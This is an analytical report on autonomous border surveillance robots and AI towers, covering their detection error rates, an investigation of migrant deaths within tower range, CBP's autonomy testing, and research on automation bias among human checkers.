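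San Antonio's airport ran a more useful trial in 2024 because it gave a Knightscope robot specific jobs. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that during a month of testing, the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and was slow to respond to door alarms. The airport then turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease. This was one customer's judgment of one robot, but navigation should be easier in an airport than on a hillside.

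Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, now says that neither technology nor people can do everything and that combining them can be powerful. This is a notable concession from a maker of autonomous robots, although supplying guards gives the company a second source of income.

### Humanoids at two borders

Humanoid robots can in principle use stairs, doors and tools designed for people. But they have to balance on two legs, and a fall can damage them or hurt someone nearby.

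The Chinese company UBTech has signed a $37 million deal to supply its Walker S2 humanoid for border crossings with Vietnam. According to ForkLog, the buyer is a robotics centre in the coastal city of Fangchenggang, and the pilot would have the robots guide travellers, manage crowds, patrol, carry goods and help with inspections. TechRadar's *UBTech strikes deal with China to assist at border crossings* reports that the robot can change its own battery in under three minutes. That would be useful at a checkpoint with flat floors, spare batteries and staff close by, but would do little for a robot miles out in the desert. The contract shows that a customer wants the robots, but only the pilot can test how many of these jobs they do well.

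In the United States, the company Foundation has offered DHS a humanoid called Phantom. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says in Fox News' *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches* (2026) that Phantom can distinguish people from other obstacles, walk over uneven ground by itself and map its surroundings. According to La Jornada, the robot would flag suspected crossings for human agents to deal with. Pathak also says the company has demonstrated the technology to DHS officials and is starting to negotiate contracts with national security agencies.

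DHS told Fox News that it had no agreement, pilot or active prime contract with Foundation. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) has a headline that goes further than this evidence supports, since attending a company's presentation doesn't commit a department to buying anything.

Pathak concedes that weather resistance is a major limitation of the current Phantom, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border*. Foundation sent two of the robots to Ukraine in 2026. RBC-Ukraine reports that they could carry only 20 kilograms, were not fully waterproof and had too little battery for long operations. Foundation's managers still considered the first results successful. The trials also showed that such robots need stronger joints and must be able to get up after a fall, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли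 вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). About 20 motors move the robot, and even a minor fault can disable one, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*.

Foundation has unveiled a second model, which it says keeps out rain and dust and can carry 91 kilograms. The company plans to begin production in early 2027, but it ran short of cash in October 2026 and paid its staff late. Until someone outside the company tests the new model, the trials of the old one are better evidence, and they provide no sign that a Phantom could patrol the border overnight without help.

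### Controllers that learn from large datasets

Engineers used to program many robot movements one by one. Newer controllers are neural networks trained on many recorded movements, often together with images and text from the internet. They take in camera images and an instruction, such as "clear the table", and produce the movements directly. Because the training covers many places and objects, developers hope the robot will cope with new ones.

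Robots have made real progress indoors. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. The company ran those tests itself, and mistakes in housework, such as dropping a plate, do less harm than following the wrong person. Foundation says its new control system, Cortex II, can learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a robot can do the task reliably on unfamiliar ground.

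Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI systems can perform "miserably" in conditions their training didn't cover. She was speaking about AI in general, and larger datasets should make such conditions rarer. But border agencies would use robots at night, in storms and around people who are trying to hide, and makers are unlikely to have much training data from those situations. Better controllers may help a robot stay upright, but they can't fix a drained battery or a lost radio link.

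Before relaxing supervision, an agency could test the robot for several weeks on the terrain it would patrol, including at night and after rain, and cut the communication link without warning. Independent observers would record each time a person had to steer the robot, restart it or carry it back. An operator could be on call if the robot needed help once a month, but would be needed almost constantly if it needed help every hour.

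## How reliably the machines detect and identify people

A tower with full power and a working data link can still miss a person walking past, or send agents to a cow it mistook for a person. An operator who looks at the picture can recognise the cow, but the tower sends no picture of a person it missed. Human approval can therefore correct false alarms but not misses, so the miss rate matters a great deal in deciding what a tower may do alone.

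### From radar echo to alert

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures how long the echoes take to return, which gives the distance to whatever reflected them. An object moving towards or away from the radar also changes the frequency of the echo. The software uses that change to distinguish a walking man from the hillside behind him, but it has to ignore branches swaying in the wind.

The tower turns its camera towards movement, so someone who has collapsed under a bush may never set off an alert. For rescue, the tower has to detect people while they are still walking, and the software or an operator then has to keep track of them.

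At night the tower depends on a thermal camera, which measures the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. A person stands out clearly against cold ground. But the deadly summer heat in the Arizona desert can reach 120°F (49°C), as a Border Patrol chief warned in a video quoted in *Deaths persist in Arizona desert, despite fewer migrant crossings*. Sunlit ground can become hotter than skin, and as it warms or cools past skin temperature, the contrast almost disappears and the camera can miss a person.

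An image classifier, a program trained on many labelled pictures of people, animals and vehicles, then labels the object. It gives each possible label a score, and the system raises an alert if the score for "person" passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the tower miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold chooses the balance between these errors well before an operator sees any alert.

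Anduril's software can tell a human from a bird or an incoming cruise missile, according to the Big Bend Sentinel's *border patrol installs new surveillance towers in big bend region* (2021). Those distinctions are much easier than telling a group of people from a herd of cattle on a dark hillside, since missiles and birds don't move like people.

Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose the radar picks up 97% of the people who cross, the camera finds 97% of those, and the classifier correctly labels 96% of the people in the camera's pictures. The whole system would then detect and correctly label about 90% of the people who cross.

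Makers and agencies usually describe a tower by its range. Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border* repeats a claim that an Anduril tower can detect a human at 2.8 kilometres, and EFF gives a range of up to 7.5 miles for an older type of camera tower. A range is the distance at which the equipment can detect a person in suitable conditions. It doesn't measure how many of the people within that distance the tower will detect.

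### What a picture can settle

An agent could in principle learn from an alert that something is there, that it is a person, who the person is and what they intend. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and there is less evidence for it.

Detecting that something is there is the easiest task. The buried sensors of the 1990s could do it, but in the inspector general's 2005 sample, more than 90% of the responses to their alerts were to false alarms. Knowing only that something moved does little to help an agent decide whether to drive out and look.

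Anduril claims success at telling people from other things. Its press release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST)* (2024), credits the company's work with "hundreds of thousands of autonomously identified incursions". That total doesn't measure reliability, because the towers could reach it while missing as many people as they found. Outsiders would need the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to judge reliability, and the government may not have either. DHS does not track measures of the towers' success or failure, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in Newsroom America's *Illinois Democrat Cites MIT Technology Review Investigation* (2026).

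Agents' recollections are the best available substitute. According to Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza*, several agents told MIT Technology Review that the towers, in their early years, missed 10% to 15% of the events they should have detected. Newer software may do better. These estimates may also be too low, because agents learn about a missed crossing from footprints, another sensor or a phone call, and can't count one that left no trace.

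Identifying a person takes a much better picture than detecting one. Suppose a camera zooms in on a person 2.8 kilometres away until its image, 1,920 pixels wide, spans 100 metres. A standing adult would be about 33 pixels tall, which may be enough to tell a person from a cow. The face would be three pixels wide, far too few for face recognition. The camera could zoom in further, but it would then cover very little ground, and hot air rising from the desert would blur the image.

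Independent tests of face recognition mostly use cameras much closer to people than those on towers or drones. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that British police used on people walking past street cameras. At the usual setting, it recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 faces. Those results tell us little about how well software would recognise someone from a tower miles away, or from a drone overhead when the person is wearing a hat. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has funded work on recognising people from up to a kilometre away by combining the face with body shape and gait, which suggests that the face alone is often not enough at that distance. However accurate the software is, it can name only people whose pictures are already in the database.

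CBP's public affairs chief, Hilton Beckham, said its towers "detect and classify" people, vehicles and animals. The agency doesn't claim that they can establish who a person is, but some of its budget documents contain less careful descriptions. One budget request called the towers "capable of detecting, identifying, and tracking illicit cross border activity", according to Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security*.

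The word "illicit" describes what a person is doing and why, which goes beyond identity. Footage of someone climbing over the border fence is good evidence of an unlawful crossing, but if a camera first picks up that person a mile inland, the footage shows only somebody walking. Testers could ask actors to carry rifles, sticks and backpacks past a tower and count how often the software confused these objects, but this would only measure object recognition. To test whether software can detect intent, they would need to know what a large number of real people meant to do, and two people with different plans can look identical on camera.

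### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a machine that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alerts if its target is rare. Suppose the towers along one stretch of border pick up 10,000 moving objects a day, and 50 of them are people crossing unlawfully. The others are cattle, deer, vehicles, residents, hikers and agents.

The figure of 50 has some basis in fact. KJZZ's *U.S.-Mexico border deaths continued even as Border Patrol arrests plummeted* (2026) reports just over 18,000 arrests this year in the Border Patrol's Tucson Sector, or about 50 a day. The 10,000 objects and the error rates are invented.

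With a miss rate of 10%, the towers would raise alerts for 45 of the 50 crossers. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would also raise alerts for 199 of the 9,950 other objects. Only 45 of the 244 alerts, or 18%, would be correct. Most alerts would be false despite the low false-alarm rate because harmless objects outnumber crossers 199 to 1.

| Crossers among 10,000 objects | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
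|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 1,265 | 10% | 2% | 1,139 | 175 | 87% |

Eliminating misses would hardly affect the operator, adding only five true alerts to a queue of 244. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise the share of correct alerts from 18% to 69%. An agency that wants its operators to trust the alerts therefore has a reason to set a high threshold, even though doing so leaves more people undetected in the desert.

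The last row uses the same machine as the first but estimates the number of crossers from the Tucson Sector's 2024 arrests, which totaled more than 463,000, or about 1,265 a day, according to KJZZ's figures. Almost nine in ten alerts would have been right. Arrests are only a rough guide to crossings, since they include people who surrender to agents and leave out those who get away. Still, alerts become less reliable as crossings fall, even if the software stays the same, so an agent who learned to trust them in a busy year may trust them too much when crossings are low.

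Better person detection can't solve the whole problem, because some false alerts are correctly labelled. A tower that alerts agents to a hiker has correctly detected a person, but one who has done nothing wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the example allows only 20 false alerts a day. If 100 residents, ranchers and hikers walk through the area each day, even a flawless classifier would produce 100 false alerts, and only a third of its alerts would concern crossers. To do better, the software would have to distinguish lawful walkers from unlawful ones, which it often can't do from a picture.

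The example also shows why misses are easy to overlook. Under the original assumptions, 9,756 objects a day would set off no alert, and only five of them would be crossers. An operator who assumed that no alert meant no crosser would be right 99.95% of the time. But the system would miss more than 1,800 people a year, some of whom may need water.

### More than 1,050 deaths within range

Marketplace's *Flaws in AI-powered surveillance tech are costing lives at the southern border* (2026) reports that officials have promoted the border's surveillance network partly because it could help migrants in distress. O'Donnell and Guo tested this claim by comparing where people had died with where the surveillance towers stood. MIT Technology Review published their investigation in September 2026 as part of a joint project with the Times of San Diego.

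Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) describes a 15-month investigation that included interviews with more than 45 people, among them Border Patrol agents, medical examiners and former White House advisers. The reporters combined more than 1,700 Arizona cases from the aid group Humane Borders with nearly 1,000 from No More Deaths, mostly from California and New Mexico. Texas has no shared public record of migrant deaths, so they requested files from sheriffs in 17 counties and received usable ones from 14, which added more than 1,500 cases. After they removed deaths without a precise enough location, nearly 4,000 remained.

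To locate the towers, they started with EFF's map, which shows almost 600 of the roughly 800 in use. They checked the positions against satellite images and used older images to estimate when each tower was built. Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, helped them roughly estimate times of death from descriptions of the bodies and scenes. Finally, they modelled the terrain to estimate whether a hill would have blocked the tower's view.

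More than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, about a quarter of all the deaths the reporters analysed. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. More than 110 of these people had died since 2021 near Anduril's newer, autonomous towers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026).

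José Morales Bernal died of exposure in New Mexico in 2024, near three new surveillance towers made by Anduril. VirasoroVirtual's *Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026) reports that workers at a nearby landfill noticed him in the morning and found him lying motionless on the sand hours later. They called the Border Patrol, whose agents arrived after 45 minutes and found him dead. He lay 360 feet from the closest tower. Another 18 people died that year in the same stretch of desert, within range of the same three towers.

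In another case, a man and his 30-year-old brother walked more than a kilometre within range of two AI-equipped towers. When the brother had trouble breathing, the man dragged him into the shade. Agents came only after the man waved at a helicopter, and by then his brother was dead. A 24-year-old woman died in a place that should have been in clear view of an Anduril tower, according to the reporters' terrain model. Her body lay there for weeks until agents on patrol found it.

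The mountains east of San Diego have some of the densest surveillance on the border. Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, crossed there in September 2025 and sent her family voice messages as she walked, according to Perlmutter's *She died at the San Diego border* (2026). In the last one she said she couldn't go on. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, and an Anduril tower 1.4 miles away behind a hill, but about two weeks passed before anyone collected her remains. The Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases in four years in which searchers found remains within range of a tower, according to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). MIT Technology Review's terrain model suggests that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those places.

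### Why a death near a tower does not prove a missed detection

A tower may have detected the person and sent an alert that nobody acted on. The reporters couldn't rule this out in most cases, because the Border Patrol doesn't disclose which alerts preceded a death and normally deletes the footage.

It is also uncertain whether a tower was already standing when someone died near its site. Most remains in southern Arizona lie undiscovered for several months to a year, according to KNAU's *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (2026). Of eight deaths reported to Pima County's medical examiner in April 2026, five involved complete skeletons. If a person died in March and a tower went up nearby in June, a hiker might find the bones in November and the death could be wrongly counted as within the tower's range. Hess's method and the satellite images reduce this error, but neither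 gives exact dates.

A tower's range also overstates the area it can cover. Because of hills, some towers can see only 10% of the area they are supposed to watch. Most of the deaths did not occur in these blind spots, so terrain can't explain the overall result. A terrain model may still miss a bush or boulder that hid someone from the camera, and it can't show whether the tower was working that day. In 2024, 30% of the towers in one older camera programme were broken, according to an internal Border Patrol memo cited in EFF's *U.S. Border Surveillance Towers Have Always Been Broken* (2024).

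The count also leaves out people who survived. If towers cover a quarter of the places where people walk, about a quarter of the deaths would fall within range even if the towers had no effect. The Border Patrol recorded more than 5,800 rescues in fiscal 2023, according to Uno TV, but that total doesn't separate rescues that began with a tower detection from those that began with an emergency call.

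Incomplete data could distort the share in either direction. Miranda Haley, who helps maintain water tanks in the desert, told KNAU that recorded deaths cluster along roads because that is where people can reach the bodies. Crews also need roads to build and repair towers, so searchers may be more likely to find remains near a tower than far from one. But the reporters had no location for about 200 towers and could not count the deaths near them. They regard 1,050 as an undercount, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026).

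The total is therefore weak evidence about how often the towers fail, but the individual cases are stronger evidence. Most of these people had to walk through a tower's range to reach the place where they died, so the tower had several chances to detect them. Nineteen deaths in a year within range of the same three new towers suggest a repeated failure, in detection or in what followed it, rather than the bad luck that might explain a single death.

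### Failed detection and failed response

The agents who spoke to MIT Technology Review described both failed detections, in which no alert reached anyone, and failed responses, in which somebody knew, or could have known from an alert, but help didn't arrive in time. The table lists their accounts, mostly as Uno TV reports them, with a remedy for each.

| What happened | What failed | What might have helped |
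|---|---|---|
| Software labelled groups of people as cattle | Detection | People checking a sample of what the software discards |
| Rafts covered with tarpaulins set off no alert | Detection | Trials with people who are hiding |
| The system lost people when a group split up or moved from one tower's area to the next | Detection, after a good start | An automatic warning that a track has ended |
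| Cameras were out of order | Detection | Repairs, and a display that shows operators the gap |
| Too few agents were free to answer alerts | Response | More agents or rescue crews |
| Agents held back to see which way a group was going | Response | A time limit on waiting, and none where someone seems ill |
| A camera operator saw migrants fall into a river, but help came late | Response | Rescue crews stationed closer |

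Requiring an operator's approval would not have prevented any of these failures. Where the response failed, a person was already involved, and another approval step might have lengthened the delay. The agents who held back made the kind of human decision that an approval rule is meant to protect. Waiting may have been sensible police work in some cases, but it becomes dangerous when agents can't tell from a distance whether the people they are watching have enough water.

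Volunteers sometimes gave the authorities the coordinates of lost people whom searchers later found dead. Even a perfect detector would not have saved them, because the authorities already had their locations. An agency that responds to the investigation only by buying better software would not solve this part of the problem.

The accounts don't show which kind of failure is more common. Agents may find it easier to blame the machine, and its makers may find it easier to blame the agents. The question matters for oversight because the remedies need the same staff, and someone who spends a shift checking what the software discarded can't also drive out to answer an alert.

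### The replies from Anduril and CBP

Anduril told MIT Technology Review that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that a death near a tower doesn't mean the tower missed anyone. The company also said terrain, obstacles and the limits CBP sets for privacy reduce the area a tower covers. It suggested some of the findings were inaccurate but didn't specify which.

The company is right that range and coverage differ, and the reporters' finding about towers with a 10% view supports this. But the reporters tested the terrain explanation, and it did not account for most of the deaths. The privacy limits are harder for outsiders to assess, because they would need each tower's settings on the day of the death. CBP offered to keep its San Clemente tower from scanning residential streets, so such limits can be real, though they seem unlikely to explain a death in open desert.

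Anduril's reply also raises a problem for CBP as a buyer. If a tower can see only a tenth of the circle drawn around it, a map of overlapping circles will make the border look continuously watched despite large gaps. Planners who rely on the advertised range may put rescue crews in the wrong places. They could avoid this by mapping what each tower can see from its position, much as the reporters did.

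Replying for CBP, Beckham described what the towers do and said the agency evaluates them by their effect on detection, coordination, agents' safety and mission outcomes. CBP did not answer questions about particular deaths. Officials who had overseen border security under the last four administrations told the reporters they thought deaths near the towers were rare or didn't happen, and none could point to a government analysis like the reporters'.

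Geoff Boyce, a geographer at University College Dublin who worked on the study of towers and deaths in Arizona, told the reporters that the cameras probably provide useful information in some places and conditions, but don't perform as well as the makers, the Border Patrol and DHS claim. The evidence supports his view better than it supports CBP's general assurances or the view that the towers don't work at all.

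### What CBP's "autonomy test" has shown so far

CBP needs a way to decide which new towers meet Congress's requirement for autonomous functions. In April 2026, Commissioner Rodney Scott announced that four vendors had passed the "autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop. Scott also wants all the towers to feed into one central system, which could help with handovers between towers, when agents say the system can lose track of people.

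In FedScoop's account, Scott didn't name the four vendors, explain what a tower had to do to pass or give any error rates. GDIT is presumably one of the four, since CBP has certified its towers. Reason reported in July, citing The Intercept, that only Anduril could meet the legal requirement immediately. This is compatible with four vendors passing, because a company can pass a test with one tower and still be unable to deliver dozens. Scott said the immediate concern was whether vendors could get the equipment to build the towers.

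A tower could pass a test of autonomy and still perform badly, because turning the camera, labelling an object and sending an alert without help all count as autonomous even when the label is wrong. To help decide how much supervision a tower needs, the test would have to measure both kinds of error, in terrain and weather like those where the tower will stand.

Measuring the miss rate requires staged crossings, because nobody can count the people a tower missed during ordinary use without a separate record of who was there. If 30 testers walk past a tower one at a time and it detects all of them, CBP can be about 95% confident that the miss rate in those conditions is below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 detections in a row. Thirty walks on a cool evening would not show how the tower performs on a hot afternoon, so each important condition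 needs its own trials. The trials should include people walking among cattle, groups that split up, and someone who walks into view and then lies down.

False alarms are easier to measure. If a tower network picks up thousands of harmless objects a day, a week of normal operation will produce plenty of alerts, and testers only have to check each one. They should also record how many unlawful crossers were in the area, because the share of alerts that are correct won't hold in a week with fewer crossers.

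CBP may already have some of the material it needs to test the software. A privacy document quoted by EFF states that records used to train the Anduril towers' software "should not be deleted". Testers could use labelled images from these records to check new versions, provided the maker had not trained the software on those images. They would still need staged crossings as well, because the saved images would not include people who were never in a tower camera's view.

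The trials could also measure response times. A tester could lie down within range of a tower, with a medic out of view, while observers timed when an alert appeared, when an operator opened it and when an agent arrived. If the alert came within a minute but the agent took three hours, CBP would know that it needed to speed up the response on that stretch of border rather than improve the software.

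## Whether human checkers catch the machine's errors

A tower that labels a cow as a person does little harm if the operator who opens the alert spots the mistake. Supporters of prior approval and of supervision by exception both rely on operators to catch such errors when it matters, but Green objects that agencies have not shown that operators can. Psychologists have studied how well people catch machines' errors since the 1990s, though mostly with pilots, students and online volunteers rather than border agents.

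Much of the research on human checkers concerns automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output, as when an agent sends officers after a "person" that the picture shows to be a calf. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an operator ignores a figure on live video because the software hasn't marked it. Automation bias is well enough established that the EU's AI Act names it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

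People can also reject a machine's output when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. An agency therefore needs to know how many of the machine's errors its operators catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.

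### A reliable aid in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published a much-cited experiment with two colleagues in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had only the instruments, while the other half also had a program that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this second group that the program could fail but the instruments were always right.

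Each student faced 100 events. The program failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, states that students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the program also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

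Students who had the program still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students who didn't have it. But the program alone was right about 88. The students caught 5.64 of its 12 errors and failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the events it had handled properly, so their checking improved on its output by less than one event in 100. Some of those 4.97 were probably slips by students busy with the joystick rather than deliberate decisions to overrule the program.

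General distrust of the program didn't protect the students from error. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they relied on it anyway. Those who said it had relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Operators' own accounts of how carefully they check alerts are therefore poor evidence of what they do.

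The students' commission errors are relevant to an operator who sees an alert and a picture on the same screen. The operator's task should be easier, because looking at the picture is the main job rather than a distraction from steering. The omission result probably understates the problem on the border, because the students could always see their gauges, whereas a tower operator may never see what the software discards.

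### Following a robot through smoke

Urgency can make people more willing to follow a machine that has already failed. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a room, and then they set off a smoke alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

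Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, in which a hidden researcher steered a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. When they later opened the door and saw smoke, it pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in by. The researchers told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, but they followed it too. Volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

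In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, so the researchers suggest that time pressure led the volunteers to treat this one as an authority figure. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into danger. The result doesn't show how many would have followed a plain arrow on the wall. The finding applies best to agents who receive a drone's directions during a chase and have to act at once. An operator in a control room with several minutes to look at a picture is under much less pressure.

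### Advice on whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would change a grave decision on a robot's advice. The 135 participants in their first experiment saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children so that they would take the task seriously.

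When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about the missile 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, not much better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, most participants also deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

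Deferring may have been reasonable. Someone who is right 72% of the time should accept the answer of an independent adviser who is right more often. The participants never learned whether the robot's earlier answers had been right, so they could not tell that it was guessing. They also had to rely on memory because the symbol had gone. A border operator can look at the picture again, which should make a mislabelled cow easier to catch than the robot's errors were. A second look would help less with a blurred image labelled "person with a long rifle", because the operator may remain just as unsure.

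### Robots that search a building first

Other experiments come closer to the work of a drone that scouts ahead of officers. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from 196 online volunteers who searched simulated buildings after a robot had reported whether gunmen were inside. A search took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but meeting a gunman added a 20-second penalty only in light armour. Half the buildings held gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

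With those numbers, a volunteer who had only the robot's report should have worn heavy armour every time. If the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance they were there, so light armour would take nine seconds on average. The volunteers couldn't work this out because they didn't know how often the robot failed. Officers approaching a group that a drone has reported as unarmed would face the same difficulty, since a report that is usually right can still be too unreliable to act on.

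Akash and colleagues also varied what the volunteers could see. In one version, the robot gave only its report and its advice on armour. A second version added a bar showing the level of danger it had measured, and a third added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers fitted a statistical model of trust to the volunteers' choices and found that, in most situations, the version with the images was the most likely to make a trusting volunteer stop trusting the robot. They attribute this to volunteers being able to see when its advice was faulty. The images also tended to increase workload. These results support sending agents the images along with the label, at least when they have time to look at them.

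Trust questionnaires may not help an agency select operators who are neither too trusting nor too suspicious. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed three similar experiments, one with 53 cadets from the US Military Academy. In two of the experiments, a standard trust questionnaire didn't predict how often people complied with the robot. In the third, people who described themselves as more trusting complied less often.

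Behaviour was more informative. Among the 148 participants in that third experiment, those who followed the robot's advice immediately after its first mistake followed its later advice about 19 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The pattern was weaker among the cadets. Because the robots were right most of the time, the experiments don't show who was best at catching errors. They do suggest that an agency should watch how candidates respond to a machine's mistakes rather than ask how trusting they are.

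Higher trust is not a sign of better checking. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), participants searched a town for gunmen after a drone had scanned each site. In one of the two experiments, participants placed more trust in a program that learned each person's priorities and adapted its advice to match, but the team performed no better by objective measures.

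### Experience, cadets and officials

Familiarity with AI may affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most experience.

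The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether training moves anyone along this curve. If it does, a short introductory course could leave operators more overconfident than no course would. Operators who use the same tower every night would also learn its particular faults, which general knowledge of AI doesn't cover.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Military education may be the reason, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were all from one academy and answered later than the public sample, which came from nine countries. They also volunteered for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Even if training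 did cause the difference, a 12-minute survey of future officers is weak evidence about agents who check alerts all night.

Studies of people in real military settings are scarce. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions, found that participants advised by a robot often doubted its moral authority, and none wrote of following it blindly. This is encouraging, but written answers may not predict what people do, since the pilots who shut down their engines also gave sensible answers on paper.

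The best evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines comes from research on officials' desk work. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

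The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern, so the evidence for selective deference comes only from the public. But the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits cases, and the researchers suspect that this had made the officials more careful than usual.

These results contradict Skitka's less than they seem to. She compared people with and without a machine's help, whereas the Dutch experiments compared two sources of advice, and people can follow both too readily. The Dutch work also raises the concern that operators at border agencies may question most alerts but accept those that match their idea of a smuggler. Their overall record could then look good even if nearly all the errors they missed affected one group of people. A trial of operators should therefore report results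 separately for each group.

### When review reduces errors

Human review can make a system worse as well as better. Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A checker catches a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a share *r* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*.

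If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and a human checker wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs, then 1,000 outputs contain 50 machine errors, and the checker adds 28.5 more. If the checker catches 80% of the machine's errors, 10 remain, and the total falls to 38.5, or 3.85%. If the checker catches only 30%, 35 remain, and the total rises to 63.5, or 6.35%. The checker has to catch at least 57% of the machine's errors to break even.

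The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a human checker to improve on it. If the machine were wrong only 1% of the time, a checker who overturned 3% of its correct outputs would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every machine error. People may also catch a smaller share of errors as a machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

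Tower alerts are at the other extreme. In the earlier example of a quiet stretch of border, 199 of 244 daily alerts were false, an error rate of 82%. An operator who caught 80% of the false alerts and wrongly dismissed 3% of the true ones would remove 159 errors a day and add about one. Even a poor checker would help, so having a person review each alert before officers set off is easy to justify. But *c* is zero for objects that set off no alert, unless somebody looks at what the software discarded.

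The experiments give a rough idea of what *c* and *r* can be. The students in Skitka's simulator gained so little because the program was wrong 12% of the time, and they caught 47% of its errors but mishandled 5.6% of the events it got right.

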